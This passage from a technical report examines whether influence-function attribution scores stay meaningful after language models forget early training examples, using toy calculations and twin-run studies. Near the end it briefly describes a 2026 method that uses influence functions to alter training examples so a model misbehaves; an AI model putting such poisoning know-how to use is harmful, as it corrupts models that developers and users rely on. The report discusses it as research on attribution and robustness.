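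In larger Pythia models, later text and weight decay worked less strongly against the memorized sequences. Bordt and colleagues also found that OLMo-7B needed about 5.9 times as many tokens as OLMo-1B to forget the same benchmark questions, which matches the ratio of their sizes. Nobody has yet measured retention with twin runs at several model sizes, so it is unclear whether the 21% retention for early documents in a 1-billion-weight model would be higher in a much larger one.

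## Whether influence estimates are meaningful after forgetting

Suppose an influence ranking credits a model's answer to a page from the first hour of training, and billions of later tokens have since undone whatever that page did. The ranking then seems to give credit for nothing. The sceptical argument generalizes this worry:

1. An influence estimate is meaningful only if it reports a real effect of the example on the finished model.
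2. Later training erases most of a single example's effect.
3. Standard influence functions score examples at the final weights, without regard to when the model saw them.

Many influence scores therefore credit effects that no longer exist.

Speck and Shepard come closest to stating this directly, writing that an attribution number is "a fact about when it was taken" and that methods aimed at a finished model measure the effect where it is smallest. Lee and colleagues call a static interpretation of influence "fallacious". By contrast, Mlodozeniec and colleagues defend influence functions as predictions about many possible training runs, and Schioppa and colleagues argue that they remain useful for correcting a model's errors. This report adds the argument that combines the three premises, the toy calculations below, the verdicts on the four test cases and most of the practical advice.

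### What a score has to report

The best objection to the first premise is that a score can measure something real other than a surviving effect. It might measure how the finished model would respond to more training on the example. Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions can at most predict the result of a limited amount of further training. Researchers can test such a prediction by giving the example more weight for a few training steps and measuring the model on the query again. This test works whether or not the model has forgotten what it first learned from the example.

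The formula needs only a page's gradient, so even a page the model never trained on, such as one written yesterday, can get a high score. Such a score is meaningful, but it can't support the claim that the model gives an answer because it was trained on a certain page.

The other candidate is an average over training runs. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) uses one such average, the memorization score, which measures how much training on an example changes the model's prediction for that example. The paper gives the example of a picture of a cat labeled "chair". If 60% of models trained with this picture call it a chair, compared with 5% of models trained without it, the memorization score is 0.55, which is a property of the dataset and the training recipe.

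But a company releases only one of those models. If that model is among the 40% that don't call the picture a chair, the score is still 0.55, but the label has no visible effect on the model's answer. Averaging removes the noise between runs, but it can't recover an effect that is systematically forgotten in every run.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that the linear datamodeling score, which is used to validate attribution methods, already tests predictions of an average over training runs. A method that scores well may still be wrong about a particular released model, unless the test fixes the seed and the data order.

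Rege argues that disagreements about attribution in adaptive learning are usually about which comparison is meant, not how good the estimates are. A fully specified comparison states what is changed, what happens to the later data, and which outcome is measured. By that standard, the first premise is too strong as a general rule. It is correct for claims about where a released model's behavior came from, which is what most people who ask for attribution want to know.

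### Erased, undetected or replaced

OLMo documents from early in mid-training kept about a fifth of their peak effect. This supports the second premise as worded, but the effect did not disappear. Speck and Shepard detected no effect at the end of their GPT-2 runs, but they would probably have missed a remainder of that size. They state that their final results are not evidence that one example has no effect.

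Their runs also show that a single measurement can mislead. At every step, they recorded the difference in training loss between an altered run and its twin. For the passage about the invented pianist, the average difference was 0.0008 nats when the passage entered training and 0.00007 ten steps later, at step 210, but it exceeded 0.01 within about a hundred steps. A measurement at step 210 alone would have missed nearly all of the later divergence. These figures measure how far the runs diverged in general, so they don't show that the model's memory of the passage returned.

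An example's influence can also shrink while the model keeps, or even adds to, what it learned from that example. Wang and colleagues describe an early document about quantum computing. If many similar documents follow, removing the first one makes less and less difference, because the later ones cover the same concepts. If none follow, it keeps more of its influence. They distinguish this loss of influence from catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it had learned earlier.

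Repetition further limits the second premise. In the OLMo experiment, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, and the model even improved on arXiv papers it hadn't been trained on. The premise is therefore reasonable for one document that appears once in training, though neither twin-run study covered a pretraining run on trillions of tokens. It doesn't extend to everything the model learned from a collection of documents.

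### What the final weights preserve

The third premise is the least disputed. Bae and colleagues state that influence functions cannot account for when an example appeared during training. In their digit experiment, Wang and colleagues found that the influence function gave an example the same score whether they removed it from only the last pass or from every pass, although the two removals had different results.

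Trajectory methods such as data value embeddings and MAGIC model the decay, so the sceptical conclusion doesn't apply to all attribution. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with suitably falling learning rates, the error of the propagation formula stays bounded however long the run is. Tests with practical optimizers were less reassuring, and predictions were worst for the earliest batches. For most large pretrained models, outsiders have neither the saved training steps nor the compute these methods need.

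A more interesting objection is that the curvature at the final weights may already account for part of the decay. It does in a simple case. Take the one-number model with half the squared error as its loss, and train it once through 1,000 examples at a constant learning rate of 0.1. An example followed by *k* others ends with a weight of 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ in the fitted number. The average over all positions is

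(1/1,000) × Σ 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ = (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰)/1,000 ≈ 0.001.

The influence function also treats every example as having a weight of 0.001. The match holds for other values too. With learning rate η, curvature σ and *T* steps, the average effect of a unit push on the weights is (1 − (1 − ησ)ᵀ)/(*T*σ), which approaches 1/(*T*σ) as *T* grows. Higher curvature makes each later step erase more of the push, and dividing by the curvature lowers the score accordingly.

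So the formula gives every example the same weight, which is the correct average. The table compares this weight with the actual weights under the constant rate and under a rate of 1/*t*.

| Step of the example | Actual weight, constant rate | Actual weight, rate 1/*t* | Weight implied by the influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | practically 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 950 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
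| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

As the sceptic predicts, the score under the constant rate is too high for 956 of the 1,000 examples, usually by many orders of magnitude, and too low for the last 44.

Under the 1/*t* schedule, the score is correct for every example. Later training has still erased most of the tenth example's effect, leaving only 1% of its initial weight, and the influence function does not account for training order. The second and third premises therefore hold, but the conclusion is false. The argument also needs the premise that the scores are larger than the effects that remain at the end of training.

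Whether that holds for a real model depends on its learning-rate schedule and how curvature varies between directions. Banaei and colleagues found nearly equal final effects for early and late documents, which looks more like the 1/*t* column than the constant one. They didn't compute influence scores, so we don't know whether the scores would have matched the size of the effects.

### A passage seen once, early

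The sceptical argument is most convincing for a passage unlike anything later in the training data. The passage's effect on the model peaks and then declines, and an influence score computed at the final weights does not reflect that rise and fall.

The score may even rise as the effect disappears. Suppose that training on the passage raises the probability of one of its tokens from 0.5 to 0.9, and later text lowers it back to 0.5. The size of the gradient with respect to the token's logit is 0.1 just after the exposure and 0.5 at the end of training. The passage's estimated influence on itself scales with the square of this size. If the gradient's direction and the curvature stay the same, the estimate is therefore 25 times as large at the end, when the effect is gone, as it was at the peak. Scaling gradients to length one, as TrackStar does, prevents this but also discards the information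 about strength.

Speck and Shepard did not compute influence scores, but their models would allow a direct test. One could score the passage about the invented pianist using a finished model trained with it and the twin trained without it. If the two scores were about the same, they would give almost no information about whether a model had trained on the passage, let alone whether the effect of that training survived.

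Without such a comparison, a high score for a passage seen once is poor evidence that the passage changed the finished model. The OLMo results suggest that a small effect often survives. But the variation between documents was larger than the average effect, so we can't assume that any one document had the average effect.

### A fact in many wordings

Suppose that every tenth example in the constant-rate run states the same fact. Each statement loses 65% of its weight before the next one arrives, and the early ones have practically no weight left at the end. But together the statements always hold between 6% and 15% of the total weight, depending on how recently the last one appeared.

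The influence function gives each of the hundred statements a weight of 0.001, which adds up to 10% for the group. Nearly all the individual scores are wrong, but the total is about right. Forgetting is therefore a strong objection to attributing the model's knowledge of the fact to one particular page, but hardly an objection to attributing it to the hundred pages together.

Weights in this toy model add up, but summing scores in a language model can badly underestimate the joint effect of redundant pages. This error comes from the linear approximation and would exist even if the model never forgot anything.

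### A forgotten example with a lasting result

An early example may help a model learn from later text even if the model eventually retains none of the example's own content. Suppose two weights, *u* and *v*, both start at 0, and the model answers a certain question correctly when their product is 1. The later examples have the loss ½(1 − *uv*)². The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so these examples can't change either weight while both are 0.

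An early example on another subject raises *u* to 0.1. It also sets a third weight, *w*, to 1. This weight stores the example's wording, and every later step halves it. With a learning rate of 0.5, ten later examples bring *uv* to 0.999, while *w* falls to 0.001. The model has forgotten the early example almost completely. But without that example, *u* and *v* would still be 0, and the model would never have learned the answer.

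The influence function gives the early example a score close to 0, because the query's gradient is almost 0 by the time the model answers correctly. An exact derivative through the whole run would also be close to 0, because giving the example slightly less weight only delays the learning a little, and the run ends in nearly the same place. Detecting the example's importance requires removing it altogether.

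Real networks start from random weights, so a missing example would more often delay a skill than prevent it, and other text could usually teach the same skill. Lee and colleagues briefly removed data while training a small network and showed that timing can matter, but their results don't establish that forgotten examples often leave lasting skills in large models.

The final-weight score is misleading here, as the sceptic claims, but it misses a real effect rather than crediting one that has disappeared. Measuring how well the model retains the example's own text would miss that effect too.

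### Two identical documents

If a model sees the same document at steps 950 and 1,000 of the constant-rate run, the final weights of the two copies are 0.0005 and 0.1. An influence function gives both copies the same score. As a measure of what each exposure did to that model, the score is too high by a factor of two for the first copy and too low by a factor of a hundred for the second.

Equal scores would have been about right in OLMo's mid-training, but only because the learning-rate schedule happened to leave early and late documents with nearly equal effects.

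Equal scores are correct, however, if they are meant to estimate each copy's average effect over random shuffles of the data, because each copy is equally likely to come first. Rege argues that in systems that collect their own data, attribution should apply to each occurrence of a text rather than to the text itself, because the same content can have different consequences at different times. Ordinary pretraining has a similar ambiguity, since a publisher whose article appears twice probably wants one answer for the article, while an engineer looking for a bad batch wants a separate answer for each occurrence.

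### Paying and crediting authors

Forgetting is a weaker objection to influence-based payment than it seems, because paying authors for the effect left in the finished model would make their income depend on when their text was used in training. A developer could then pay less by training on licensed text first.

An average over random data orders avoids both problems, and in the toy model the influence function equals that average. A payment scheme could reasonably use this average if the contract specifies it as the basis for payment. Writers of near-copies would still be underpaid.

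Wührl and colleagues suggest that blanket licenses could provide some financial incentives without fine-grained attribution. But a writer can establish a reputation as an expert only if readers learn which contributions are hers. Influence scores are a poor basis for that credit, even when accurate, because the most influential text often doesn't state the claim. A source that supports the claim serves the reader better, and its value doesn't depend on what the model has forgotten.

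Payment also doesn't settle consent. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* stresses that a measured contribution never amounts to permission to train on contested data.

### Proving that a text was used

An influence score can't prove that a text was in the training data, because a score can also be computed for a text the model wasn't trained on. Evidence that a text was used has to come from comparing the model's predictions with those of a suitable reference model, and forgetting makes this evidence weak for any single document.

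Banaei and colleagues calculated that if only 0.2% of a large pool of documents had been in the training data, more than 99 of every 100 documents flagged by their test would be false positives, even with the exact twin as the reference and a false alarm rate of 1%. If half the pool had been in the training data, 79% of the flagged documents would have been flagged correctly.

Repeated and formulaic texts are easier to detect. At the same false alarm rate, the test detected 6% of arXiv papers after one exposure, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight, though the figures for repeated papers are based on only about a hundred pairs each. It detected 52% of StackExchange posts after one exposure when the threshold was set using other posts on the site.

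A claimant with a whole collection is in a much better position than one with a single document, if comparable texts that the model never saw are available. The test needed 13 matched pairs when the reference was the exact twin, 14 when it was a model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was the public checkpoint from before mid-training, which is the most realistic reference for an outsider. Early documents were about as detectable at the end of training as late ones, so forgetting helps the developer less than one might expect. But a failed test on one document is no evidence that the developer left it out of the training data.

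### Debugging a behavior

An engineer who wants to correct a model's current behavior doesn't need the first premise. Changing some examples only has to change the model over the next few training steps, and influence functions can sometimes predict that effect. Besides relabeling the examples that supported an error, Schioppa and colleagues tried fine-tuning on examples that opposed it. The fine-tuning worked well for their sentiment model but not for their image classifier, where only 54% of the opposing examples had the correct label.

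Such corrections may not last. Luo and colleagues describe Infusion, a 2026 method that uses influence functions to choose and alter training examples so that a model will misbehave. It changed behavior reliably only in image models, and its effects in language models shrank further with longer training. An engineer should therefore test a correction again after any further training.

The sceptical argument has force when the question is how the behavior arose, because that is a question about the training history. If a model started giving dangerous advice halfway through training, its final weights may be a poor guide to the cause. It makes more sense to find the checkpoints between which the behavior appeared and attribute the change over that interval. Wang and colleagues' method can compute influence at intermediate checkpoints as well as at the end, if the developer stored the necessary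 gradients during training. The engineer can then rerun that part of training without the suspected examples, which also tests for effects that no derivative would reveal.

### Choosing training data

A developer choosing data needs to know how a change in the data would affect the model from now on, which even a perfect estimate of past influence does not measure. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* defines the value of a data change as the resulting change in some measure of the model, given the current checkpoint, the rest of the training mixture and the remaining training budget. All three change during a run. Text that taught the model a skill may since have become redundant, and text that had no effect earlier may become useful once the model has learned what it presupposes.

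The amount of available data also matters. The paper cites experiments in which training on carefully filtered text worked better at first, but training on unfiltered text worked better once the filtered text had been repeated too often.

When retention is low, repeating the example may help if later text overwrote something still useful, but it wastes compute if the model learned the same thing better from later text. A retention figure can't distinguish these cases, but the model's current loss on related test questions can help. Forgetting alone also doesn't justify moving valuable text to the end of training. In OLMo's mid-training, later documents retained a larger share of a smaller peak, so the move would have gained almost nothing.

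A developer can settle the matter with a short trial that branches from the current checkpoint, with and without the proposed data.
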